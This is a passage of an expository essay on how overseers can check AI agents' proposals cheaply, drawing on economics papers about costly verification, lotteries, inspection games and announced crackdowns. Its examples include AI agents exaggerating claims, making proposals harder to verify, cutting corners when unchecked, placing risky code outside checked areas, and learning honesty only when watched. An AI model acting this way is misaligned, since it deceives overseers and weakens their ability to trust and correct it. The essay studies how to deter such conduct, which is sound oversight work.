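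This gives proposers a reason to make their proposals harder to check. Suppose A and B are alike, each check has a price of 0.08, and the overseer favors B. A wins 42 percent of the time. If A makes its proposals more laborious to verify, raising the price of checking them to 0.18, its threshold rises to 0.42 and the overseer should now favor A. A then wins 58 percent of the time with proposals that are no better than before, and the overseer's average payoff falls from 0.608 to 0.596. B can respond in the same way. If both keep raising the price, they stop at 0.5, where no claim justifies a check and the overseer has to choose without one.

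Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman warn about this and suggest it as one reason organisations may not use their rule exactly. Only proposers who are, or could become, the favored one face this temptation. For anyone else, a higher checking cost only lowers the net claim. Training that rewards approvals could have the same effect on AI agents, reinforcing sprawling code and long reports because they win more often. The overseer could ensure that being hard to check never helps by calculating every proposer's threshold from one standard checking cost, while still subtracting the actual cost from each claim.

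The overseer could also have proposers bear the cost of proof. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) considers proposers who don't yet know what their proposals are worth and must bear a cost to find out and prove it. If the overseer asks 100 similar proposers for proof and approves the best proposal, each has a 1 percent chance of winning, so none will seek proof if it costs more than a hundredth of what approval is worth to them. She does better to ask them one at a time in random order and stop at the first value above a threshold. She should not tell proposers their place in the order, because those who know they are early have less reason to seek proof. When costs differ, she asks proposers with higher costs later, if at all, and may have to add a bonus to their values to give them enough reason to seek proof.

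### Checking after approval

Sometimes an overseer finds out what a proposal was worth only after she has approved it. A code change, for example, may look fine until people start using it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2016) studies an overseer who learns the approved proposal's true value for free, but too late to choose another. If the AI that made the proposal lied about its value, she can destroy a share *s* of what the approval was worth to that AI, for example by ending a grant early.

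If the overseer always approved the highest claim, every proposer would still claim the maximum, because a liar keeps 1 − *s* of the prize. To prevent this, a proposer with the lowest value must have at least 1 − *s* times the chance of approval of a proposer with the highest value. With *s* = 0.9, that is at least a tenth of the chance. The overseer therefore has to approve some proposals that she knows are poor.

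The best arrangement depends on the number of proposers. With few, the overseer accepts claims only within a limited range and approves the highest, breaking ties at random. Everyone above the range claims the top of it and everyone below claims the bottom, so she can tell proposals apart only within the range. As the number of proposers grows, she has to narrow the range, because a low claim's chance of winning shrinks faster than a high claim's. Eventually the range shrinks to a single threshold, and proposers say only whether they are above it. She shortlists all those who say they are, adds each of the others with some fixed probability, and picks a winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, she picks from everyone.

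Two proposers are enough for shortlisting if *s* is 0.5 and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bar is 0.586, and a proposer below it has a 29 percent chance of joining the shortlist. A proposer above the bar wins 71 percent of the time, and one below it wins 35 percent, exactly half as often. The overseer averages 0.586, slightly less than the 0.608 she gets by paying 0.08 for checks before she decides. A free late check can therefore be worth less than an early one she pays for. Adding proposers helps only up to a point. At *s* = 0.9, her average can't exceed 0.76, and she reaches that limit with six proposers.

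The penalty in this model falls only on the proposer. If an approved proposal does harm, the overseer bears that harm whether or not she punishes anyone, so late checks suit changes she can easily reverse.

### When the overseer doesn't know the odds

To calculate *t\**, the overseer has to know how a proposer's values are distributed. She may not know this for an AI agent released last month. She could instead look for the rule with the best guaranteed average, whatever the distribution is.

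Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, find that an overseer who knows only each proposer's average value should approve the proposal with the highest average and ignore the claims. In the worst case, the proposers also know only these averages, so their claims add no information and checking them wastes money.

Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, go further. They note that many rules share the best guarantee but do needlessly badly when conditions are better than the worst case. They look for rules that no other rule beats across the board, and find a favored-agent mechanism that qualifies in each of three situations. Here is how these mechanisms would perform in the two-proposer example if the values were in fact independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1:

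| What the overseer knows | Net claim B has to exceed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The exact distributions | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| Only that values lie between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.593 |
| Also that each average lies between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1, so she never checks | 0.500 |
| Also that the two values are independent | 0.4 | 0.607 |

Oddly, she does worse when she learns something about the averages. Once she knows A's average is at least 0.4, she can guarantee 0.4 by approving A's proposal without checking it. If the values might be related, checking could lose her that guarantee, because B's claims might be high only when A's value is even higher, and she would be paying for checks she didn't need. If she knows the values are independent, she learns nothing about A from B's claim, and a net claim above 0.4 is always worth pursuing.

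The last row is encouraging because a rough idea of the averages, together with independence, gives the overseer almost everything that exact knowledge would. Neither the thresholds nor the choice of whom to favor depends on checking costs, so a proposer can't become favored by being hard to check.

But independence is a strong assumption for AI proposers. Copies of one model working on the same task may well succeed or fail together. In that case, when B makes a high claim, A's proposal is probably good too, and the overseer gains less from a check. She can more safely treat values as independent when the agents come from different developers or work on unrelated problems.

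### Imperfect checks and broken promises

The favored-agent mechanism gives nothing to an honest proposer with a low value, unless that proposer is the favored one. Without a penalty, such a proposer loses nothing if a check catches it lying, so the mechanism stops deterring lies as soon as checks miss some of them.

The overseer could then give low claims some chance, as she does when she checks after approval. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that their *s* can also stand for the probability of discovering the truth, so the same minimum chance for the weakest proposer applies when a check catches 90 percent of lies. Ben-Porath and his co-authors show that when checks are almost perfect, a rule close to theirs is close to the best, and that when checks are useless, she should approve the proposal with the highest average. They leave open the cases in between, where most reviews of AI-written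 work probably fall. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), which studies groups deciding whether to adopt a common project, finds that imperfect checks can make it best to treat all very strong claims alike and all very weak ones alike.

A check can also reveal more than the proposer knew. An agent may sincerely expect its method to work, but the reviewer who runs it finds that it doesn't. The overseer may then want to check a second proposal, so one check may not be enough. *Sequential Information Acquisition and Optimal Search* (Khalfan and Vohra, 2024) solves this problem for a single proposer with imperfect knowledge of its proposal's value. If the best rule distinguishes between claims at all, it always checks strong claims and approves the proposal only if the check goes well, while giving weak claims a small chance of approval without a check. Khalfan and Vohra only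 conjecture a similar answer for several proposers. According to *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024), the mechanism with one favored proposer extends to several when the overseer can approve more than one proposal, at least if checks are perfect and each has a price.

The overseer also has to keep two promises. Suppose A is the favored proposer and honestly claims 0.1, while B claims 0.39. Under the rule, she must approve A's proposal, although she believes it is much worse than B's. If she approves B's instead, A will learn to exaggerate. She can avoid this temptation by asking A for a claim only after B has cleared the threshold, since she doesn't need it before then. The promise to check is harder to keep, because she has to spend 0.08 confirming a claim she already believes.

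## Approving more proposals than can be checked

An overseer with one approval to give can always check the proposal she means to approve, but with 20 approvals and 10 checks she has to approve some proposals unchecked. Erlanson and Kleiner work out the best rule for this case in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*. Their overseer gives *m* approvals to *n* proposers and can't impose penalties. She can make *k* perfect checks before she approves anything, where *k* is less than *m*. They have in mind a government that issues a fixed number of work permits to skilled immigrants and can verify only some applications.

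### How much checking honesty requires

Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that the overseer approves a proposal whose proposer truthfully claims a value of *t*, and let *A*(*t*) be the chance that she checks it. She has no reason to check a proposal she is going to reject, so a liar who claims *t* wins with probability *P*(*t*) − *A*(*t*). Let *φ* be the chance of approval for the honest claim that does worst. Nobody gains by lying if, for every claim *t*,

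*A*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t*) − *φ*.

The overseer has to check each claim often enough that a false version of it wins no more often than the least favored honest claim.

If *φ* is zero, she has to check every proposal she approves, so she can use only 10 of her 20 approvals. To use them all, she has to give poor proposals some chance of approval. If we add up the condition over all the proposers, we find that she needs at least *m* − *nφ* checks. She has only *k*, so *φ* must be at least (*m* − *k*)/*n*, which is 0.1 in the running example.

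Suppose again that 30 of the 100 proposals are sound and that every proposer knows whether its own is. The overseer draws 13 of the 30 proposals claimed to be sound, checks ten of them, and approves all 13 if the checks find nothing. She also approves seven proposals drawn at random from the 70 whose proposers admit they are unsound. A proposer who admits this therefore has a 10 percent chance of approval. If it lies instead, it joins 30 others claiming soundness and must be one of the three drawn but not checked, so its chance is slightly lower, at 3/31. If everyone is honest, the overseer approves 13 sound proposals, compared with about eight if everyone claims a 10 and she uses her checks to weed out failures. If other proposers lie, lying becomes even less attractive, because more proposers compete for the three unchecked approvals and fewer for the seven random ones.

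The drawback is that she approves seven proposals she knows to be unsound. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, every proposal is worth something to the overseer, so a lottery approval never does harm. If unsound proposals can do harm, she may prefer to leave some approvals unused. Each approval beyond the tenth adds on average 0.3 sound proposals and 0.7 unsound ones, so it is worth giving only if an unsound proposal does less than three-sevenths as much harm as a sound one does good. That may be true of small experiments, but probably not of changes to a payment system.

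A developer could reward honest admissions directly in training rather than with an approval. If the reward were worth about a third of an approval, the overseer could give all 20 approvals to sound proposals and check ten of them, since a liar would win approval only 10/31 of the time. But agents might then learn to submit poor proposals just to collect the reward for admitting that they are poor.

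### Three proposers, two approvals and one check

Erlanson and Kleiner illustrate their rule with three proposals, each equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1. The overseer can approve two and check one. If she approves two without checking either, their total value is 2 × 0.5 = 1 on average. If she knew all three values, she would approve the best two, which are worth 0.75 and 0.5 on average, for a total of 1.25.

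The overseer can keep all three proposers honest by checking the highest claim, approving it if it is true, and choosing at random between the other two proposers for the second approval. The highest value averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.375, so she gets 1.125 on average. Lying doesn't help under this rule, because a false claim matters only if it is the highest, and she always checks the highest, while an honest proposer who isn't the highest is still approved half the time.

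Proposers therefore have more incentive to be honest than they need, so the overseer can approve some second-highest claims on merit without checking them. Suppose she sets a cutoff *s* and approves whichever of the two highest claims exceed it. If both do, she checks one at random. If only one does, she checks that one. She gives any remaining approvals by lottery to proposers below the cutoff.

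Consider a proposer whose value is below *s*. Its most tempting lie is to claim 1, and its prospects depend on how many of the other two proposers are above the cutoff:

| Others above the cutoff | Probability | Chance of approval if honest | Chance of approval if it claims 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *s*² | 2/3 | 0 |
| One | 2*s*(1 − *s*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two | (1 − *s*)² | 0 | 1/2 |

Averaged over the three cases, honesty wins with probability *s* − *s*²/3 and lying wins with probability (1 − *s*²)/2. The two are equal when

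*s*² + 6*s* − 3 = 0,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.464. At that cutoff, both honesty and lying win about 39 percent of the time. With a lower cutoff, lying would pay. With a higher one, the overseer would leave more to chance than she has to.

She does worse than with full information only when she draws lots between proposals below the cutoff. Drawing lots lowers her payoff by an average of *s*/6 if two of the three proposals are below the cutoff, and by *s*/4 if all three are. Weighted by how often they occur, these losses bring her average payoff to 1.25 − *s*³/2 + *s*⁴/4, or about 1.212.

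The lottery makes the unchecked approval safe. If the cutoff were zero, the two highest claims would always win. A proposer with a value near zero would almost never win honestly, but could win half the time by claiming 1. Raising the cutoff gives that proposer a better chance in the lottery. It also makes a liar more likely to be the only high claimant, and the overseer always checks a lone high claim.

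### Why the best rule has two cutoffs

The single-cutoff rule still wastes some checks. Someone who falsely claims a value just above 0.464 wins only about 25 percent of the time, well below the 39 percent for someone honest. The overseer could check such claims less often and use the saved checks on higher claims.

Erlanson and Kleiner prove that the best rule usually has two cutoffs. A claim above the upper cutoff wins if it is among the *m* highest, and a claim between the cutoffs wins if it is among the *k* highest. The overseer makes her *k* checks among these winners and gives the remaining approvals by lottery.

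With three proposers, the cutoffs are about 0.35 and 0.45, and the average payoff rises to 1.223. If the highest claim is 0.4, she approves it and checks it, so a liar can't slip through. She wouldn't also approve a second claim of 0.4 on merit, because she has no check left for it. The formulas in the paper give these chances:

| Claimed value | Approval if the claim is true | Check | Approval if the claim is false |
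|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Every lie now does exactly as well as an honest low claim. This requires a slightly uneven lottery. Claims between the cutoffs sometimes win on merit, so they enter the lottery less often, and the overseer has to favor them slightly when they do enter.

The gain from this refinement is small when there are many proposals. Suppose 100 proposals have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer has her usual 20 approvals and ten checks. The best rule approves roughly the top 11 claims on merit, checks ten of them, and assigns the other nine approvals by lottery. The approved proposals are then worth at most about 14.4 in total, compared with 10 for blind approval and 17.9 if she knew every value. If she instead checks and approves the ten highest claims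 and assigns the other ten approvals by lottery, she gets 14.0.

The simpler rule is also safer if proposers know about each other's proposals. In the three-proposer example, suppose a weak proposer learns that both of its rivals are above the upper cutoff. It would lose if it were honest, but if it claims 1, it wins whenever the overseer checks the other high claim. Erlanson and Kleiner show that their best rule always has this weakness. The favored-agent mechanism doesn't, and neither does the simpler rule, because anyone who lies their way into the top ten is certain to be checked. An overseer whose AI agents can read each other's submissions would therefore give up little by using the simpler rule. The same is true if the agents are copies of one model, since a copy may be able to guess from its own task how well the others have done.

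Both rules require checks before the approval takes effect, and the best rule also requires strong commitment. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studies an overseer facing a single agent and finds that the overseer's preferred equilibrium no longer includes random inspection when she can't fully commit.

Erlanson and Kleiner assume all the proposals arrive together and leave open how to spread a fixed number of checks over proposals that arrive one at a time. *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) solves a related problem in which each check has a price, instead of the number of checks being fixed. The best rule again uses cutoffs, and it also limits how many agents can wait in the queue and how many unallocated items the overseer can hold.

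### Proposals that ask for amounts

When an agent asks for an amount of something, such as computing time or money, or for a level of access to a system, the overseer can grant part of the request. She then doesn't need a lottery to make modest claims worthwhile. The carbon-permit regulator studied by Brzustowski and Erlanson grants a basic amount for requests below a cutoff and cuts the larger requests that she doesn't audit.

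The regulator sets the size of the cut to deter lies. Let *θ* be the basic amount and *Q*(*t*) the chance that she audits a request for *t*. If she doesn't audit it, she grants *θ*/(1 − *Q*(*t*)) or *t*, whichever is smaller. A firm that falsely asks for *t* gets nothing with probability *Q*(*t*) and at most *θ*/(1 − *Q*(*t*)) otherwise, so on average it gets at most *θ*, which it could have had by asking for very little. Under the best rule, every false request above the cutoff yields exactly *θ* on average. If one yielded less, the regulator could audit that request less often or cut it back less.

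In their worked example, there are two firms and one audit. The right amount for each firm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and *θ* comes to about 0.161. Their formulas give:

| Request | Chance of an audit | Granted after an audit, if true | Granted without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | no audit | 0.16 |
| 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
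| 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A firm that needs 0.30 gets 0.25 on average if it is honest and 0.16 if it lies, so it has a reason to tell the truth. The largest percentage cuts are to requests of about 0.36, which the regulator reduces by 31 percent if she doesn't audit them. She audits a request between about 0.20 and 0.36 only when the other firm asks for less, so she has fewer audits available for these requests and has to rely more on cutting them.

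Randomizing which requests are audited saves a lot. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies an overseer who doesn't randomize. If audits are cheap enough, her best rule lets the agent choose any amount up to a threshold, or request an audit and get the right amount. Brzustowski and Erlanson compare auditing with and without randomization in a case where each audit costs the overseer about 0.13. Without randomization, she gives 0.18 to everyone who asks for less than 0.5 and audits everyone else. With randomization, she gives 0.20 to everyone who asks for less than 0.33 and audits larger requests with a probability that rises from zero to 77 percent. This reduces the share of requests she audits from 50 to 37 percent, and the combined cost of audits and wrong amounts falls by about 23 percent.

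They also show that the regulator benefits if the numbers of firms and audits grow in proportion, because the share of large requests then varies less. By the same logic, two overseers who each have 50 proposals and five checks should do better by pooling them. But pooling would help less if the agents tended to make large requests at the same time.

Partial grants suit some requests better than others. An agent that asks for write access to a live database can often make do with a copy. But an experiment that needs 100 hours of computing may produce nothing useful if it gets only 77. Brzustowski and Erlanson rule out such cases in their main analysis by assuming that each further unit of shortfall does at least as much damage as the one before. Where that isn't true, they replace the partial grant with a lottery between larger and smaller amounts, which brings back the randomness in Erlanson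 and Kleiner's rule.

### Setting a checking rate for each claim

Das and colleagues also make lies pay about equally, but their overseer can impose penalties and has no limit on approvals. Each claim *k* earns a payment pay(*k*), and a proposer caught making it falsely loses pen(*k*) in total, including the payment. To hold the value of a lie down to *u*, she checks claim *k* with probability

*p* = (pay(*k*) − *u*)/pen(*k*).

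Suppose the possible payments are 1, 2 and 3, and a proposer caught lying loses the payment and a further 1.5. A proposer who deserves the lowest payment gets 1 by being honest, so *u* is 1. The formula then gives a checking probability of 0 for claims of 1, 0.29 for claims of 2 and 0.44 for claims of 3. At these rates, either lie also earns her 1 on average. In one of the paper's simulations, about 65 percent of agents deserve the lowest payment, 33 percent the middle one and 2 percent the highest. If a batch of 100 agents has this mix and all of them are honest, these rates require about ten checks.

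She can save checks by setting *u* higher and accepting some lies. Proposers who deserve less than *u* will then lie, and the rest will be honest. In Das and colleagues' simulations, enforcing honesty is worthwhile when most agents deserve the lowest payment. When most deserve the highest, the overseer does better to let everyone claim it, because audits would mostly confirm true claims. She can also get all the liars to make the claim that does her least harm, by checking that claim slightly less often than the formula says and the others slightly more often.

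However, ten checks may not be enough to bring honesty about. If all 100 proposers claim 3, ten checks expose each of them to only a 10 percent chance of being caught. Claiming 3 falsely is then worth 3 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.55, more than an honest claim of 1 or 2. This is why Das and colleagues plan for the worst equilibrium. They show that everyone claiming the top payment remains an equilibrium, whatever the checking rule, unless the number of checks exceeds

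*n* × (highest payment − second-highest payment)/(penalty for the highest claim).

Here that is 100 × 1/4.5, or about 22. With more checks than this, the overseer can choose a rule under which honesty is the only equilibrium, and she will use only about ten of the checks if everyone is honest. But the rule constructed in the proof is strange. If more proposers than expected claim 3, she spends every check on those claims, and if the mix of claims differs from what she expects in any other way, she checks nobody. This makes every dishonest pattern unstable, but the proof doesn't show how proposers would reach the honest one.

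Das and colleagues prove that the overseer gains nothing by looking at the claims in a batch before setting her checking rates, provided that each check has a price and penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. If one claim earns twice as much as another, for instance, its penalty must be no more than twice as large. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fine meets this condition. Fixed rates can support every pattern of claims that rates adjusted to the batch can. Adjusting the rates can only rule out the worse patterns, and the overseer can also do that by moving fixed rates slightly off the point where proposers are indifferent.

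The proof assumes so many proposers that no single claim changes the overall mix. With only three, the other claims matter a great deal, and Erlanson and Kleiner's overseer looks at all the claims before deciding what to check. Even with many proposers, the overseer has to know roughly what share of them deserve each payment. If she doesn't, she can use Das and colleagues' method of trying different sets of rates and gradually favoring those that have worked best. Its average shortfall per batch, compared with the best fixed rates in hindsight, is at most proportional to one over the square root of the number of batches, so four times as many batches halve the guaranteed limit on the shortfall.

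When all successful claims win the same prize, there is no reason to check some doubtful claims more often than others. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider an agency that scores applicants partly on what they report about themselves. If everyone above a fixed score gets the prize, the best policy is to audit every winner who might not have qualified without lying, all with equal probability, since liars would otherwise choose whichever claim the agency audits least. The agency shouldn't audit applicants who would have qualified on the facts it already knows. Likewise, an overseer shouldn't use her own checks on claims that software can confirm.

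Matters are harder when only a fixed number can win, as with the 20 approvals. Estornell and colleagues show that auditing all the winners at the same rate may then fall short of the best policy, but by no more than

max(0, 1 − (1 + *c*)*B*/*m*),

where *B* is the number of audits, *m* is the number of winners and *c* is the fine, measured in units of the prize. The shortfall is in how much a proposer can gain by lying. With ten audits and 20 winners, it is at most half a prize without a fine and a quarter of a prize with a fine of 0.5. It is zero once the fine is as large as the prize, because lying then never pays.

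Auditing winners at equal rates works worst when strong claims are rare. Suppose there are three applicants, two prizes and one audit, and hardly anyone truly has a high score. A liar will usually be the only applicant reporting a high score, and in that case auditing the highest score would always catch the liar. If the agency audits the two winners at equal rates, half the time the audit goes to someone who claimed nothing special. But Estornell and colleagues prove that equal rates are the best the agency can do if applicants may know each other's reports and the agency wants honesty to be each applicant's best strategy whatever the others report.

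Their agency always gives the prizes to the highest scorers who survive the audits, so there may still be some reason to lie unless the fine is large enough. Erlanson and Kleiner's lottery removes that reason by changing who gets approved. A small penalty reduces the need for the lottery. In the running example, the overseer has to approve seven unsound proposals if she can impose no penalty, an average of 3.5 if the penalty is worth half an approval, and none if it is worth a whole one.

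## What changes when proposers know the checking rule

The checking rules described so far assume that the overseer keeps her promise to check. Without that commitment, proposers respond to what she will actually want to do.

### An overseer who cannot commit

Economists study this problem with the *inspection game*, in which neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. Suppose an AI agent can do a task properly or cut a corner, and its report looks the same either way. If it cuts the corner, it gains 1 if the work passes and loses 4 if a check exposes it. The overseer loses 1 for each check she makes, and a cut corner that she misses does 20 units of harm.

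| | Overseer checks | Overseer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works properly | Agent 0, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |
| Agent cuts the corner | Agent −4, overseer −1 | Agent 1, overseer −20 |

If the agent always works properly, the overseer has no reason to check. If she never checks, the agent cuts the corner. If the agent always cuts the corner, she always checks, and then the agent would do better to work properly. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. She checks 20 percent of the time, which is the deterrence threshold, so the agent gains nothing on average by cutting the corner. The agent cuts the corner just often enough that checking makes her no better or worse off on average. A check lowers her payoff by 1 and avoids a harm of 20 whenever the agent has cut the corner, so the agent does so 1/20 of the time, or 5 percent.

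Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive this equilibrium for one AI model that solves problems and another that audits it. If *c* is the price of a check, *h* the benefit of catching a cheat and *e* any extra cost of auditing honest work, their formula for the share of cheating is

(*c* + *e*) / (*h* + *e*).

With *c* = 1, *h* = 20 and *e* = 0, this is 5 percent. If a check also delays honest work, causing a loss of 1, the figure rises to 2/21, or about 9.5 percent, because the overseer is more reluctant to check.

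Now suppose that the overseer can commit. She announces that she will check slightly more than 20 percent of tasks, and the agent stops cheating. The table compares the two overseers, and shows what happens if the penalty rises from 4 to 9:

| Overseer | Penalty | Tasks checked | Tasks with cheating | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot commit | 4 | 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Cannot commit | 9 | 10% | 5% | 1.0 |
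| Commits | 4 | just over 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Commits | 9 | just over 10% | 0 | 0.1 |

With a penalty of 4, both overseers check about a fifth of the tasks, but the one who can't commit loses five times as much. She loses 0.2 per task to checking, plus an average of 0.8 per task because the agent cheats unchecked in 4 percent of tasks. She keeps checking because the agent sometimes cheats, while the committed overseer checks because she promised to, even if the agent never cheats.

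The higher penalty doesn't help the overseer who can't commit. It makes cheating less attractive, so she checks less. Cheating stays at 5 percent because that rate depends only on her own costs and benefits.

Tsebelis drew this conclusion about police and the public in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He reached it again in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two other models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one in which each side has more than two options. *Does Punishment Matter?* disputes it, using findings mostly from British studies to rebuild the game, and concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law.

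Penalties can matter when the number of checks is limited. In the game above, the overseer can check as often as she likes. If she has only ten checks for 100 tasks, she can check at most 10 percent of them, and with a penalty of 4 every agent cheats. Raising the penalty above 9 brings the checking rate needed to deter cheating below 10 percent, and cheating falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. Raising it further only lets her check less.

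### Keeping the promise to check

Once everyone is honest, the overseer is tempted to skip checks unless they take no extra money or time. That would be true for an auditor who is on the payroll and has nothing else to do, but few reviewers are in that position.

An overseer who can't commit to a checking rule can reduce cheating by lowering the cost of a check. If a check costs 0.5, the cheating rate falls to 2.5 percent. She can also delegate the checks to a reviewer who gets a bonus for each cheat he catches. A bonus worth 40 to him has the same effect as halving the cost of a check.

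*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing a reviewer with known-bad proposals, and these can also motivate him to check. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted flaw and he gets a bonus of 20 for finding one, checking is worth his while even when the agents never cheat. The overseer must pay the bonuses and make sure that no planted flaw ends up in use.

Commitment is harder to maintain when both sides are AI models that are still learning. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, training does not settle at the equilibrium. When the solver is mostly honest, the auditor learns to stop auditing, and the solver then learns to cheat. They address this with a controller that keeps changing the rewards for both.

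They tried it with a small coding model, the solver, that could write a program or decline, and an auditor that could write a test to expose a bug. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards. Over 80 rounds of training, the share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent, compared with 60 percent under the best fixed rewards. This was a single training run, and it measured wrong answers rather than deliberate cheating. On 400 new problems, the solver gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with simple fixed rewards (57 percent compared with 84 percent), but it declined so often that it also solved fewer problems.

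The paper's own model implies a simpler remedy. A developer could fix the audit rate above the threshold and train only the solver. The auditor then can't learn to stop auditing, but the developer has to keep auditing honest work.

### Announcing where the checks will fall

Even a committed overseer has to decide how much to reveal. She could announce only her overall checking rate, or tell some proposers that she will check them and the rest that she won't.

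Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show why the second option can be better. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, half would never commit a crime and half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two types apart. If they choose the 50 at random, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being checked, so 50 people offend. Now suppose half of the population has brown eyes, eye color has nothing to do with crime, and the police announce that they will check only the people with brown eyes. No brown-eyed person offends and only 25 of the others do, which halves the crime rate with the same number of checks.

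The announcement is essential. If the police concentrated on brown-eyed people without telling anyone, each person would still see a 50 percent chance.

The general argument uses a graph of how the share of people who offend changes with the probability of a check. In the example, the curve stays flat at 50 percent and drops to zero only when a check is certain. A straight line between its two ends passes through 25 percent at the halfway point, below the curve. The police can reach any point on that line by dividing people into two groups, so concentrating checks helps wherever the curve rises above such a line. Eeckhout and his co-authors prove that the police never need more than two groups, and that when they get more resources, they should enlarge the heavily checked group rather than check it harder. In the example, a 51st check lowers the crime rate from 25 to 24.5 percent.

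Spreading checks evenly is better where the curve falls below the line. Suppose that half of 100 proposers stop lying at a 10 percent chance of a check and the other half only at 40 percent. Ten checks spread evenly deter 50 proposers. Concentrating the same ten checks on 25 proposers, at 40 percent each, deters only those 25.

Copies of one AI model that all face the same rewards probably have similar thresholds, which favors concentrating the checks on some of them. The software team that accepts every sound change receives 100 changes, 70 of them unsound, and has ten checks and a penalty of 4. If the team spreads its checks evenly, each change has a 10 percent chance of being checked, and proposers claim that all 70 unsound changes are ready. If the team instead tells 48 randomly chosen proposers in advance that it will draw all ten checks from their group, each of them faces a 21 percent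 chance, just above the threshold. Proposers in that group then admit that about 34 changes are unsound, and only the other group's 36 unsound changes come with false claims.

The team can do even better by handling the changes in batches. If the first 48 proposers are honest, only about 14 of them will claim to be ready, and checking 21 percent of those takes three checks. The remaining seven checks let the team promise the same rate to another 33 proposers, who will also be mostly honest and leave about five checks for the last 19. Ten checks can therefore deter all 100 proposers, though some of them have to wait. Batching frees fewer checks if many proposers are honestly mistaken, because they also claim that their unsound changes are ready.

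Lemos and Stein (2010) describe a related chain reaction they call "cascaded retreat". If the police ticket only the fastest drivers, each driver slows down to avoid being among them, so a driver then stands out at a lower speed.

Announcing which group will be checked works only if nobody can switch groups. Eye color is hard to change, but an agent might be able to choose which part of a program to edit or when to submit its work. If the overseer announces that she will check every change to the payment system, an agent may put risky code elsewhere. She can prevent this by assigning each task to a group at random before the agent starts.

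The overseer also has to be able to commit to the checks she announces. Once the announcement has worked, all the false claims are in the group she promised not to check, so she will want to move her checks there.

Announcing the groups has a further drawback specific to AI. If an agent is still in training, telling it whether it is in the checked group means that training rewards it for being honest when checked and for lying when unchecked. It may learn to be honest only when it expects a check. Announcing the groups is therefore safer if the agent's training has finished or if the developer leaves the unchecked tasks out of training.

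### Speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and his co-authors tested their theory with police records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and mid-2003. The police had two radar machines and announced some of their speed checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. An announcement named a section of highway and a period of about six hours, but not the direction or the exact spot. The researchers estimated that a driver had a 20 to 24 percent chance of passing a working radar in an announced period, and a 1 to 2 percent chance otherwise.

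This setting meets most of the theory's conditions. The police planned the announcements at least a month ahead and seem to have kept to the plan. Drivers had little reason to switch groups. Slowing down by 20 km/h added about three minutes on a 40 km section, and the alternatives were to take a country road with traffic lights or travel at another time of day.

Announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5.0 to 15.5 percent on one highway, 8.0 to 18.7 percent on the second and 1.9 to 8.6 percent on the third, depending on which other factors the analysis included. Only 3 to 5 percent of drivers had been driving fast enough to get a ticket, so at most about one driver in a hundred changed behavior. As with Olken's road builders, a very large rise in the probability of a check had a modest effect.

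The records also support the prediction about extra resources. The police were limited mainly by how many tickets they could process, and that capacity more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. They used the increase to make announcements about five times as often, while the chance of passing a radar in each announced period stayed roughly the same. But the data can't show that spreading the checks evenly would have worked worse, because the police used only two levels of checking and the shape of the curve between them is unknown.

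Criminologists have an older explanation for why crackdowns work, which is that people overestimate the risk for some time after the police leave. Lawrence Sherman recommended publicizing crackdowns and ending them secretly, but warned that the bluff would lose its effect if overused. In the model by Eeckhout and his co-authors, crackdowns work without a bluff because everyone knows the true probability. An overseer who deals with the same agents every week can rely on this approach more safely than on a bluff.

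### Announcing what the checks will cover

An overseer can also decide whether to reveal which features of a proposal she will examine. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studies the same choice for school exams. Suppose a course has ten topics, an exam can cover three of them, and knowing a topic is worth 1 to a student if it comes up. If the teacher keeps the three topics secret, the student expects each of the ten to come up with probability 0.3. If learning a topic takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2, he learns all ten for a secret exam but only three for an announced one. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, he learns none for a secret exam and three for an announced one. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students for whom learning takes more effort and be less specific with the others.

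In the overseer's case, the "cost of learning" is what an agent gives up by being honest. Suppose she can verify three of the ten statements in each proposal. If a 20 percent chance of a check is enough to deter a false statement, she should keep her choice of three secret and get ten honest statements. If deterrence takes a 50 percent chance, secrecy will get her no honest statements, so she should announce which three she will check and treat the other seven as unverified.

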